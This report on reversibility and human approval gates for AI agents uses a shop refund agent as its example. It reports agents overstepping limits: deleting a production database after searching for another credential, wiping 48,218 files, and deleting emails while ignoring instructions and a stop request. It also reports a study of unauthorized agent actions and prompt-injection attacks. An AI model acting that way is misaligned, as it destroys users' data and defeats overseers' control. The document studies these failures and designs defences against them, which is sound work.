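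MCP lets the maker of a tool attach hints, such as whether the tool only reads, whether it is destructive and whether it reaches outside systems. Waghmare and Sufi translated these hints into classes for the 481 tools where they could make the comparison. The classes differed from their own labels for 118 tools, or about a quarter. No hint covers compensation, so the two differed for every R2 tool in the comparison. If the shop relied on the hints, 20 tools that need approval under the labels would run without it, and 41 others would need approval that the labels don't require. The comparison doesn't show whether the hints or the labels are right more often, because nobody has checked most of the labels against what the tools do.

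A review of 150 of the tools gives more reason for caution. Sufi, the reviewer, rated 148 of them, agreeing with the draft label for 75, rating 67 higher and rating six lower. The review was not independent, since Sufi is one of the paper's two authors and mostly approved batches of ratings that an AI had proposed.

The disagreement was greatest for the tools labelled R1. The review included all 31 and kept only one in that class, moving 15 to R2, ten to R3 and five to R4. Part of the gap arises because the draft labels leave out incidental notifications, such as an automatic email to everyone who follows a document, while a reviewer who counts them will often conclude that an outsider has seen the change. R1 is also the class in which an agent can change things without asking, so wrongly labelling a tool R1 is a serious mistake.

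Waghmare and Sufi then tested an approval gate based on the classes, which requires a person's approval before any call in R2, R3 or R4. They replayed recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and counted how often the gate would have requested approval. On 1,209 harmless runs it would have done so 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for a simple rule that requires approval before every write, so the classes didn't reduce the number of requests. In the 456 retail conversations, each would have requested approval 776 times, or about 1.7 times per conversation. Evidently no retail tool made changes that were restorable enough to skip approval.

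The gate did better on runs in which an attacker had planted instructions for the agent. The researchers could identify the harmful action in 29 successful attacks. The gate would have asked about all 29 actions, and the simple rule about 18. The gate would have caught the other 11 only because it treats a visit to a web page as a possible leak once the agent has read private data. A web address can carry information to whoever runs the site, so a call that seems only to read a page may also disclose private data. For example, if the shop's agent looks up a parcel on an unfamiliar tracking site and puts the customer's name in the address, the site's operator receives her name.

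### When the undo does damage

Restoring an earlier state can destroy work that somebody has done since. Suppose the agent makes a mistake while editing a returns policy, and a colleague then corrects another paragraph. Restoring the copy saved before the agent's edit removes both the mistake and the colleague's correction. Waghmare and Sufi tried three ways of undoing an edit on four small test files.

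| What happened after the agent's edit | Restore the saved copy | Restore only if nobody has changed the file | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Restores the file | Restores the file | Restores the file |
| A colleague edited another paragraph | Erases the colleague's work | Leaves the file for a person | Removes only the agent's edit |
| A colleague edited the same line | Erases the colleague's work | Leaves the file for a person | Leaves the file for a person |

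A three-way merge compares the versions of the file from before the agent's edit, just after it and now. It can then remove the agent's changes and keep any later ones, unless the two overlap.

The same problem is easier to miss in databases. In another test, the agent created a table, a colleague added a row, and the agent undid its work by deleting the table. The database then matched its original state, so a check that compared the two would have reported a perfect recovery, even though the colleague's row was gone. A test of an undo procedure therefore has to check both that the mistake is gone and that later work survives.

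A conditional undo avoids much of this damage. Suppose the agent enters a lamp's price as $4 instead of $40, and a colleague later changes it to $45. A conditional undo writes $40 only if the price is still $4, so it keeps the colleague's price, which an unconditional undo would overwrite. Similar conditional updates worked in the database tests, but the researchers made all the changes one after another, so the results don't cover two people writing at the same moment.

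Even a documented undo command can fail to restore everything. Programmers use Git to save versions of their code and merge two lines of work, and during an unfinished merge it keeps markers that record which lines it is joining. When the researchers saved a version at that point and then undid it, the standard undo command restored the files but not the markers. A programmer who carried on could then save a version with no record that the two lines had been joined. In a different test, a colleague had saved a version after the agent's, so the command to go back one version removed the colleague's version from the history and left the agent's in place.

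A public message can be undone only until somebody reads it. The agent can delete the post after that, but the reader still knows what it said. For this reason, Waghmare and Sufi classify any deliberate delivery of content to outsiders as R4, even if the sender can delete the stored copy.

Undoing an action can also go wrong. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* reports that an agent trying to undo an error mistook a user's home directory for a temporary backup and wiped it. An agent that has just made a mistake may also be wrong about the files, so a deletion meant as a repair needs at least as much checking as any other deletion.

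### Compensation

When exact restoration is impossible, the owner may still be able to compensate by taking a later action that makes up for the earlier one. *Sagas*, a 1987 database paper by Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem, describes a method that divides a long transaction into a series of short ones and pairs each with an action that compensates for it. If a step fails, the software runs the compensations for the completed steps in reverse order.

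Suppose the shop replaces a broken lamp by reserving a new one, charging $6 for express delivery and booking a courier. If the courier refuses the booking, the software refunds the $6 and then releases the lamp, but some effects remain. The customer's bank statement still shows the charge and the refund, and another shopper may have seen the lamp marked as sold out and gone elsewhere. A compensation such as the refund can also fail, for instance if the payment service is down, so the software must be able to retry it without refunding her twice.

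The order of the steps matters too. Suppose a case has five steps, one of which is an email that nobody can recall, and each of the other four has a 4% chance of failing. If the email goes first, there is a 15% chance (1 − 0.96⁴) that at least one later step fails after the customer has been told it would succeed. Sending the email last avoids this. In general, a step that nobody can compensate for should wait until everything it depends on has succeeded.

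*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes how builders of agents have adopted the saga. In SagaLLM (Chang and Geng, 2025), a language model writes the compensating actions when it constructs the workflow, and the software runs them in reverse order if something fails. A programmer doesn't have to write them, but recovery then depends on the model's judgement of what would make up for each step. An agent without a plan has no list of steps to write compensations for in advance. The shop can instead attach a compensation to each tool, so that every successful call to reserve a lamp adds "release this lamp" to the list of things to do if the case fails.

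### Searching for an undo before acting

A saga deals with failures after they happen. POLAR, the system that Kang and colleagues built, looks for a way back before each call that would change something, and blocks the call if it can't find one. People first write a list of relations between the tools in a given field, such as which tool reverses which. When the agent proposes a call, the software searches the list for a sequence of actions that would undo it, and gives each action a score from 0 to 1:

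- An exact inverse scores *w*, the list writer's confidence in the entry.
- An inverse that works only under a condition scores *w* if the condition holds at the time, and 0 otherwise.
- A compensation scores *w* × (1 − *l*), where *l* is a number for how much it fails to restore, such as a cancellation fee.
- An action that uses something up, or that has an effect outside the system, scores 0.

The sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring action, and the software blocks the call if that score is below 0.80. For example, a compensation with *w* = 0.95 and *l* = 0.10 scores 0.855 and passes. Using the lowest score means a single irreversible step blocks the sequence, but it also ignores how costs add up. Five cancellations with a $20 fee apiece get the same score as one, though they cost $100 in total.

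Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six fairly small models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. The agent scored higher with POLAR in eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. The gains were largest for the four weaker models on airline tasks, at 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. The two strongest models did worse on airline tasks with POLAR, and five of the six did worse on shop tasks.

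The actions POLAR blocked explain the shop results. With one model, gpt-oss-120B, it blocked 150 attempts to return delivered items and 103 to exchange them, because both have effects outside the system. That model's average score in the shop fell from 0.455 to 0.213. Returns and exchanges are much of what customers ask a shop for, so a rule that blocks every action that can't be undone will also block much of the agent's job.

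The airline gains may not come from the search for an undo either. In a separate test with one of the weaker models, Kang and colleagues removed every relation except exact inverses. The airline list contained none of these, so POLAR blocked nearly every change the agent tried to make. The agent's score still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system. A weak agent may do better when it can make fewer changes. The scores also measure completed tasks, not harm prevented. POLAR never carried out the undo sequences it found, so the experiment doesn't show that they would have worked.

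### What made reported losses permanent

News reports of agents destroying data are useful for checking these ideas, but the first reports are often wrong about the cause or the extent of the loss.

PocketOS makes reservation and payment software for car rental companies. In April 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, published an account titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. A coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, had taken nine seconds to delete PocketOS's live database and the backups stored with it, using a single call to Railway, the company's hosting provider. According to Particle.news' *AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, the agent had run into a problem with its credentials, searched local files for another way in and found an access token with broad permissions. Railway's system then carried out the deletion without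 requiring confirmation. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* advises caution about the details, because some of them come from the agent's own explanation.

The backups were on the same storage volume as the database, so one deletion removed both. Railway reported that it had recovered the data, and it changed its system so that deletions no longer take effect immediately. In Waghmare and Sufi's terms, the deletion was R3 for PocketOS, because recovering the data depended on another company.

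The second case is an allegation that a developer posted on Reddit in September 2026. According to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, the developer wrote that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The post has since disappeared. In the fullest explanation, from InternetUA's Ukrainian report *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the developer had asked the agent to copy some files, repair the copies and leave the originals alone. The test copy contained 614 folders that were links to the live files. When the agent cleared out the test copy, it followed the links and deleted what it found there. *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*, a French report, traces the error to a cleanup script the agent had written.

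By this account, the developer's test copy was a sensible precaution, but it wasn't separate from the originals. Git could still list thousands of file names, but it couldn't restore the files because its stored contents had been deleted too. Other Reddit users pointed out that a copy of the history on another server would have survived. Some suggested recovery software or Windows' own hidden copies, so the loss may not have been total.

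The third story turned out not to involve an agent. In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* reported that an AI agent with access to a production company's server had deleted the finished edit of a reality series, *The Challenge Sverige*. Other outlets repeated the claim, including Tom's Hardware in *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*. Gil (2026) noted in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show* that the claim came from unnamed sources. The broadcaster, TV4, investigated and found that a person had deleted the edit by mistake and that no AI was involved, according to Priestley (2026) in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*. A backup had also failed. The raw footage survived, so the producers could cut the series again, but its launch slipped from November into 2027.

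In all three accounts the deletion took moments, and how much was lost depended on whether a usable copy existed somewhere the deletion couldn't reach. Railway could recover PocketOS's data, and the television producers had their footage, but the developer's version history was in the same place as the work it was meant to protect.

### Designs that make actions reversible

The owner of a system can often make an action easier to undo by changing how the system carries it out. For example, if an agent writes letters to a drafts folder, it can rewrite or delete them freely because no outsider has seen them. Only sending them is irreversible, so the owner can put checks there. The software has to save the drafts, however. When Waghmare and Sufi closed a browser tab with unsaved text in a plain text box and then reopened it, Chromium and Firefox restored the text but Safari did not. All three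 browsers lost unsaved text in a rich-text editor. A page that saved every change to the computer recovered the text in all three.

Delayed sending keeps an action reversible for a while after the agent has taken it. The shop holds each email or payment in a queue, where anyone who notices a mistake can cancel the email or payment before it goes out. The delay is useful only if a check happens before it ends. If the shop discovers wrong payments when it reviews its accounts each morning, a ten-minute delay will let it stop almost none of them, while holding payments until after the review could let it stop most.

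Whether the wait is worthwhile depends on the size of the refund. In the earlier example, an agent wrongly pays one refund in 200. If a morning check catches 80% of these errors and the average wrong refund is $1,500, holding payments until after the check reduces the expected loss from $7.50 per request to $1.50. If the average is $15, it saves six cents per request, which hardly justifies making every customer wait a day. The shop could therefore hold large refunds and pay small ones immediately.

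With soft deletion, the software marks a record as deleted and hides it, but removes it permanently only after a set period, such as 30 days. Railway's change after the PocketOS incident follows the same principle. The agent must not have permission to delete records permanently, or it could do so with a second call. If a customer asks the shop to erase her details, though, hiding them isn't enough, so a separate process with its own safeguards has to delete them permanently.

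Backups cover damage that nobody foresaw, but they have to be stored in a different place, under an account whose credentials the agent can't find. Somebody should also restore one from time to time, since a backup that has silently failed looks the same as a good one until it is needed. If the shop takes 400 orders a day and backs up each night, restoring the whole database in the evening would lose most of that day's orders, so it is usually better to restore only the damaged records.

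Test copies let an agent make mistakes on files that don't matter. The main danger is that a copy may still link to the originals, as in the alleged loss of 48,000 files. Checking for links helps, but restricting permissions is a stronger protection. If the agent's account can't change the live files, a faulty cleanup script produces an error message instead of deleting them, even if the agent treats the live folder as a copy.

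None of these designs can take back information once an outsider has it. A delay gives the shop more time to notice that a letter contains the sister's address, but once the letter has been sent, a copy or backup can't undo the disclosure. The only protections are to stop the disclosure beforehand or to keep the information from the agent.

### The steps of a refund

The table applies the five classes to the shop's agent. If a step could go wrong in several ways, its class is based on the worst likely case.

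| Step | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Search for and open orders | R0 | Nothing changes, as long as the search stays within the shop's own systems |
| Add a note to the customer's account | R1 | The agent can remove the note, until somebody acts on it |
| Draft the letter | R1 | Nobody outside the shop has seen it |
| Place the refund in a queue | R1 | The agent can cancel it before the money moves |
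| Hand the case to staff | R2 | A needless handover costs a few minutes of a clerk's time |
| Pay the refund | R3 | Recovering the money needs the recipient's or the bank's help |
| Send the letter | R4 | The customer can't unread it |

The agent can do most of the task in the first four steps, where a mistake does little harm if somebody notices it in time. Without the drafts folder and the queue, it would write and send a letter in one call and approve and pay a refund in another, and those four steps would shrink to two. The designs keep the irreversible actions in the task but collect them into two calls at the end, after the checks on the order, the product and the amount.

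A refusal needs the same care as a payment. If the agent wrongly refuses a refund, the shop can pay it later at little financial loss, but by then the customer may have complained to her bank or bought her next lamp elsewhere. For the refusals it is least sure of, the shop could instead ask the customer for more information, such as a photograph of the damage. It can't unsend that request either, but if the request was unnecessary, an apology and a prompt refund will usually make up for it.

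## How human approval is arranged

The fifth premise requires working approval before the agent pays a refund or sends a letter. At an approval gate, software holds an action until a person, a rule or a classifier allows it.

### The parts of a gate

Suppose the agent has traced the lamp to the sister's order and wants to refund $40.

1. The agent proposes a call to the payment tool, giving the order number, the item, the amount and the card.
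2. The gate's software holds the call, so nothing reaches the payment provider yet.
3. A policy written in advance determines whether the call runs, fails or needs a person's answer.
4. If it needs an answer, a clerk sees the exact arguments of the call and what the call will change.
5. The clerk approves or refuses, and the software records who answered, when, and what the call contained.
6. The software runs the approved call unchanged, or tells the agent that the clerk refused it and why.

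Some products give the reviewer more choices. Aerocall's *Approvals* documents a tool for supervising agents that lets the reviewer edit the call's parameters or ask for changes. An edited call should go through the automatic checks again, because a clerk could type $400 instead of $40 and create an unchecked payment.

The clerk can judge only what the screen shows. If it shows the agent's summary, such as "refund the customer for the lamp", she may approve a call that sends the money to a stranger's card. The software should instead build the display from the call's arguments and the shop's records, such as "$40 to the Visa card that paid for this order, with no earlier refund for the lamp".

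The software should also store the proposed call and run that copy after a person approves it. If it asks the agent to issue the call again, the model may write a slightly different one, as happened when Zheng and colleagues produced duplicate bank transfers.

An agent that requests approval to refund a lamp may wait a minute or a whole weekend for an answer. In the meantime, a clerk may refund the lamp by phone, the customer may accept a replacement, or a manager may withdraw the agent's access to payments. Suppose something relevant changes in 2% of open cases each day, and a request waits six hours on average. About 0.5% of approvals will then be out of date when they arrive, or about one every ten days for a shop with 20 approvals a day.

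The software can save the facts behind each request, such as the price paid and whether there was an earlier refund, and compare them with the current records just before the call runs. If any have changed, it cancels the approval and asks again. DocuWriter's *Agent actions and approvals*, which documents a writing tool for software teams, describes a recheck after approval and distinguishes between approval, execution and confirmed delivery. A bank can reject a refund that a clerk approved and the provider accepted, so a letter saying the money has arrived should wait for confirmation.

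If nobody answers, the action should not run. A gate that treats an hour's silence as consent offers no protection at night.

### What a person can approve

The clerk doesn't have to approve each call separately. The table compares five things she could approve instead.

| Object of approval | Refund example | What the approval leaves unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| A plan | Find the order, check the policy, refund the lamp | The amount and the card, which nobody knows yet |
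| A single action | Pay $40 to the card that bought the lamp | Whether the rest of the case makes sense |
| A batch | Pay the 40 refunds on this list | Any wrong entry that the clerk overlooks |
| A finished product | The completed case, with payment and letter ready to go | Anything the agent did outside the shop's systems on the way |
| A standing permission | Pay refunds of up to $50 to the original card until 31 January | Each individual case within the limits |

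Anthropic added Plan Mode to Claude Code because users sometimes stop paying attention to repeated approval prompts when a task needs dozens of actions. The user reviews, edits and approves the whole plan before anything happens, and can still step in while the agent carries it out. This suits decisions about strategy, but the user approves the plan before most of the evidence is available. A clerk who approves "refund the lamp" has not approved a payment to a particular card, so the payment needs separate approval.

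Programmers have long approved finished work, and they can do the same with an agent. The agent works on its own copy of the code and submits a pull request, a proposed change that a person reviews before it joins the shared version. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who started an agent at 10 p.m. and found three pull requests in the morning. Reviewing three changes is far less work than approving a night's worth of commands. But the review covers only the code, and it could not have stopped the agent from uploading company files to an outside server overnight, so the agent also needs an isolated workspace.

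A batch approval should cover a fixed list. If a clerk approves 40 refunds and the agent then adds another, the new one needs its own approval. The software can also put unusual entries at the top, since a $900 refund is easy to miss on a page of $20 ones.

With a standing permission, a person approves a kind of action in advance. In ChatGPT, users can choose "Always allow" for some actions in personal accounts they have connected. OpenAI doesn't offer this option to members of managed workspaces or for actions that need additional safety review. A saved approval also doesn't override a workspace's restrictions.

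A standing permission to spend money needs several limits. An agent that may pay up to $50 per refund could still pay 200 refunds overnight, for a total of $10,000, or split a $200 refund into four. A daily total of $500 caps the loss at $500 if someone reviews the payments every morning. Restricting who can receive the money can help even more. If refunds can only go back to the card that paid, a stranger who talks the agent into a refund gains nothing. An expiry date on the permission forces somebody to reconsider the limits.

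### When to ask

The simplest policy is to require human approval for every action. Claude Code's original default, described in Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, required approval for every file write and every command. Nobody has to predict which actions are dangerous, but the user can't leave a long task running unattended.

Most business products decide whether to ask for human approval based on which tool the agent is about to use. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*, any action that can write requires approval by default, though the agent's author can change this. Mistral AI's *Safety and approvals* describes an agent that stops for approval before it creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything in an outside system. These rules are easy to explain and audit, but they are crude, because they treat a $4 refund and a $4,000 refund the same way if both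 go through the same payment tool.

A rule can also depend on a call's arguments. OneCLI, which controls agents' access to other software, lets users write conditions on the contents of a request, including a particular field, and can hold matching requests for a person to approve. A shop could use such conditions to require approval for any refund that goes to a new card. These rules work well for amounts and recipients, but less well for free text or computer commands. For example, a command to run a file called "script.py" doesn't show what the script does.

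Whether an agent needs approval can also depend on how easily its action can be reversed. Adwave, an advertising company, sorts its agent's actions into four tiers. The agent can read data freely, and low-risk writes such as drafts run without approval but are logged. External actions, such as sending an email or changing an advertising budget, need either a person's approval or a standing policy such as "always allow budget increases under $50/day". Spending money, deleting data and other irreversible actions always need a person's approval, and no setting removes that requirement.

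Adwave puts sending email one tier below spending money and allows standing permission for it. Standing permission is reasonable for an acknowledgement but not for an email that contains another customer's address, so a tiered system still needs rules about an action's arguments, such as an email's text.

An agent can also ask the user when it is unsure. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude Code stopped for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It stopped most often to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

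Questions from the agent are useful because no written policy anticipates every ambiguity. But an agent that is confident about the wrong order has no reason to ask. The agent can request extra approvals when it is unsure, but it shouldn't skip one that the policy requires just because it is confident.

### Instructions and enforcement

All of these policies can be implemented in software or written in a prompt. A prompt instruction is weaker because the model can misread it, give more weight to something else, or lose it from its context.

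#### An inbox in February 2026

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to suggest which emails to archive or delete. To make it wait for her approval, she relied on the instruction "don't action until I tell you to", according to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026). This had worked for weeks on a test inbox, but on her real inbox the agent began deleting messages without asking.

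Summer Yue told her OpenClaw agent to stop, but it carried on. She wrote in a post on 23 February, reproduced in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, that she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was on. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) puts the loss at hundreds of emails. The AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* records only that the agent attempted to delete them.

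The likely cause was compaction, in which software shortens an agent's history to fit the model's context. LatestLY's *OpenClaw Error* reports that the failure happened during this process. The real inbox was much larger than the test one, and compaction apparently removed the instruction to wait. The agent later told Yue that it remembered the instruction and had violated it. That reply is weak evidence against the compaction account, because a model asked about a broken rule can agree that it broke the rule even if the rule was not in its context at the time.

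The test inbox gave false confidence because it never grew large enough to trigger compaction. Yue's attempt to stop the agent had the same weakness as her first instruction because it was also just a message to the model. If the agent's account could only read and label messages, losing the instruction would have done no harm. A gate in front of the delete command would also have worked, as would a stop button that shut down the program.

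#### Overstepping in 6,864 runs

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents exceed their instructions when no software prevents it. The researchers, at Northeastern, Carnegie Mellon and the University of North Carolina, collected 44 documented cases in which an agent exceeded its user's authorization. From these they built 286 tasks in ten fields, such as office work, travel and finance. For each task, they wrote down the instruction, what counted as completing it, and which actions the user had not authorized. In one task, the agent may consult a forum about a programming error but may not post there under the user's name.

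Four models attempted every task at two levels of reasoning effort and in three agent programs, for a total of 6,864 runs. Every task could be completed without an unauthorized action, and a simulated user answered any questions the agent asked. The agents took at least one unauthorized action in 19.2% of runs, ranging from 10.5% for the best combination of model, effort and program to 26.6% for the worst.

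Better performance on the task didn't mean better behaviour. Agents overstepped in 19.1% of the runs in which they completed the task, and more reasoning made almost no difference overall (19.3% at low effort, 19.1% at high). In 87 matched pairs of tasks, ordinary pressures led to overstepping in 23.5% of runs, compared with 17.6% for malicious instructions planted in the agent's surroundings. An organisation that defends its agent only against attackers would therefore miss much of the problem.

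Agents that consulted the user before finishing took unauthorized actions in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for agents that didn't. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for the model, program, effort and field. Asking may not have caused the difference, because agents may ask more often on tasks where the limits are easier to see. The simulated user also always replied and refused every unauthorized proposal, which real users don't. Even so, some runs with a consultation included an unauthorized action, so an agent that asks one question may still overstep elsewhere.

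The 19.2% rate is probably higher than in everyday work, because Zhang and colleagues built the tasks from situations in which agents had already gone wrong. On the other hand, they counted only the unauthorized actions they had listed for each task, and the tasks were capped at five minutes. Even so, the result shows that writing down a limit isn't enough to ensure that current models keep to it.

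#### Where to put the gate

A gate works only if every route to the action passes through it. Suppose the shop puts a gate on its payment tool, but the agent can also run commands and read a file containing the payment provider's password. The agent could then pay a refund without using the tool. The agent at PocketOS similarly found a credential it was never meant to use.

Adwave therefore enforces its tiers at the only network exit from the agent's workspace. Nylas, which provides email accounts for agents, applies its sending rules before a message reaches the mail provider, because "you can’t trust the model to police itself". Both designs enforce the rules even if the model's instructions drop out of its context or its output goes against them.

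Instructions in the prompt still help, because they reduce the number of calls the gate has to refuse and cover matters that code can't easily test, such as whether the agent hints at a discount. The shop can rely on them where breaking them would do little harm.

### Claude Code, Cursor and Dots

Coding products are moving away from asking for a person's approval before acting. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode looks for dangers such as mass deletion or the theft of sensitive data. If it blocks a call, the software tells Claude to try another approach, and after repeated blocks it prompts the user. Anthropic warns that the classifier can miss risks when the user's intention is ambiguous or when it has too little information about the environment. It recommends limiting the mode that skips approvals to isolated environments.

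Vorwerck, writing on the company's own site, reports that Claude works nine times as long between interruptions in auto mode as under the old default. The customers she interviewed still add rules of their own. Nuro's engineers ban the most dangerous commands, such as those that delete a folder and its contents. An engineering manager at Garner Health stops auto mode from approving messages to other people. An engineer at the software company Gusto switches out of auto mode when he works on live infrastructure and checks each tool call himself.

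Cursor, another coding product, handles most actions with allowlists (lists of commands that may always run) and an isolated workspace. A small model reviews the rest. It can open files and search the project before it decides, so it can read "script.py" instead of guessing from the name. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that the model blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews. When it blocks an action, the agent usually receives an explanation, and only about 7% of chats interrupt the user even once.

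Cursor's team tuned this reviewer on 6,122 labelled examples from its own developers' sessions and on invented cases of rare dangers. They also ran the same cases repeatedly. If the reviewer allowed an action six times and blocked it four, they took this as a sign that the policy was unclear and rewrote it. A shop could test its own gate the same way.

OpenAI gives an illustrative count for Codex, its coding agent. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the isolated workspace and needed no review. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user under manual approval. An automatic reviewer approved 713 of them and denied seven. After the denials, the agent found a safer route in four cases and asked the user in the other three. The user answers three requests instead of 720, but no person looks at the 713 approved actions. Safety therefore depends on how many dangerous actions the reviewer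 lets through.

Dots, the personal agents that OpenAI launched in September 2026, deal with people and money more than with code. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* explains that the user chooses what a Dot may do on its own and can pause it at any time. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also describes custom rules and a separate check before a Dot acts. When a Dot has no assigned task, it uses read-only tools to look for ways to help. *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026) quotes OpenAI's example of a Dot that noticed a forgotten invoice, prepared it, and sent it after the user approved.

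Purchases require stricter approval. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a payment system that never shows the agent the card details. It is available at first only to Pro subscribers in the United States. For every purchase, the user reviews the items and the total, picks a card, and must pass a security check, such as a face or fingerprint scan, to approve. The scan proves that the cardholder is present, but not that she has read the list of items. Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, quotes OpenAI as expecting that users will later approve purchases in advance, within limits on spending, category or time.

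A customer may also use an agent to request a refund. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a Dot that sees a price drop on a television the user has bought, checks the store's policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. The customer's approval authorizes the request but doesn't establish that a refund is due, so the shop still needs its own check.

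### How often a person is involved

Anthropic's February 2026 study is the broadest study of how much agent work people oversee. Anthropic used Claude to classify 998,481 tool calls made through its public API. About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

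The 73% figure is an upper bound, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Someone who only gives instructions could also count as involved, so the figure doesn't measure how many actions a person approved. Nearly half the calls were for software engineering, and Anthropic couldn't separate real work from tests.

If the 0.8% figure is roughly right, a gate that covered only irreversible actions would send about one call in 125 to a person for approval. That is manageable for most agents, but the shop can't assume its own agent is typical. If a refund case takes ten calls and the last two are the payment and the letter, 20% of its calls are hard or impossible to take back.

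People also supervise agents differently as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in when needed. That is often enough for code on a programmer's own computer, but it doesn't protect against sending a customer a wrong letter, because the customer may read it before anyone interrupts.

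Anthropic concludes that regulators shouldn't require a person to approve every action, and should focus on whether people can effectively monitor agents and intervene. The company sells agents and benefits from lighter rules, but its records of how users behave support this conclusion.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, override it, and stop it safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends.

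The article doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. The main exception is AI that identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, where two qualified people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

High-risk systems are either AI for listed uses in areas such as recruitment, education, credit scoring, policing and border control, or AI in products that already need safety certification, such as medical devices. A 2026 amendment postponed the rules for both. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products.

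An ordinary refund agent is in neither group, so Article 14 doesn't apply to it. The article probably would apply if the same shop used an agent to decide which customers could buy on credit. Its list is still a useful test for the refund gates, especially the requirement that people can stop the system, which Yue couldn't do from her phone.

### Gates for the refund

The shop can combine the different rules so that clerks see only the cases that need them.

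| Action | Gate |
|---|---|
| Search orders, add notes, draft letters | None, but the software logs each call |
| Refund up to $50 to the original card, on the customer's own order | Standing permission, up to $500 a day in total |
| Refund a larger amount, or an order that someone else placed | A clerk approves the finished case |
| Refund to any other card | The software refuses |
| Send a standard letter confirming a refund | The software sends it once the payment provider confirms |
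| Refuse a refund, or depart from the standard letters | A clerk approves the letter |

A clerk must approve the lamp case because the customer's sister placed the order. The clerk's screen shows the customer's message, the order, the $40 payment, the letter, and the reason the case needs approval. Code has already checked the price, the product and any earlier refunds, so the clerk can focus on whether the customer is really connected to the order. The software also rejects the letter if it contains the sister's address.

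One approval covers both the payment and the letter, and the software makes the payment first. Just before paying, the software checks again that nobody has refunded or exchanged the lamp. If the payment fails, the letter stays in the drafts folder and the case returns to the clerk. If no clerk answers within a working day, the software sends the customer a standard acknowledgement and passes the case to someone else.

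Once small refunds total $500, any more must wait for a clerk, who can see whether the shop has had a busy day or the agent has started approving everything. Any clerk can also suspend all payments with a switch that blocks the payment tool. The agent never receives the payment provider's password, so it cannot pay refunds any other way.

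## How often human approval catches a dangerous action

The gates let the clerk stop a bad refund, but they protect the shop only if she refuses it. Her catch rate is the share of dangerous actions she refuses. A company can compare her catch rate with a classifier's by showing both the same actions.

### Anthropic's trial

Anthropic published such a comparison in August 2026 to support its move to auto mode. It had hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and answered permission prompts as they went. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one routine prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the answer. Only the text changed, so approving the prompt did no damage.

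The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers refused only six that the classifier allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the total caught only to 943, or 89.6%.

The testers also did worse as their sessions went on, catching about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same. Anthropic doesn't explain how the vendor chose when to make the swap. If the timing wasn't random, part of the decline may be because testers who click quickly are more likely to reach their fiftieth prompt.

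Chance can't explain a gap this large, since the margin of error on the human rate is only about two percentage points either way. But the trial may not represent real work well, because the testers weren't working on their own code. They knew less about what belonged in the project, and a mistake wouldn't have harmed them. Anthropic also sells the product it was testing, and it doesn't report how many safe commands the testers or the classifier refused in the trial. Without those figures, the catch rates are hard to judge, because a gate could catch every dangerous command by refusing all commands.

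Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. This advice is consistent with the trial, because an engineer examining one important change is in a very different position from a tester answering a fiftieth prompt. Simon Willison accepts that constant approval requests don't produce safe behaviour, but points out that the classifier still let 11% of the commands through. He prefers to run agents where they can't access data or tools that could do harm.

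### When the request is ambiguous

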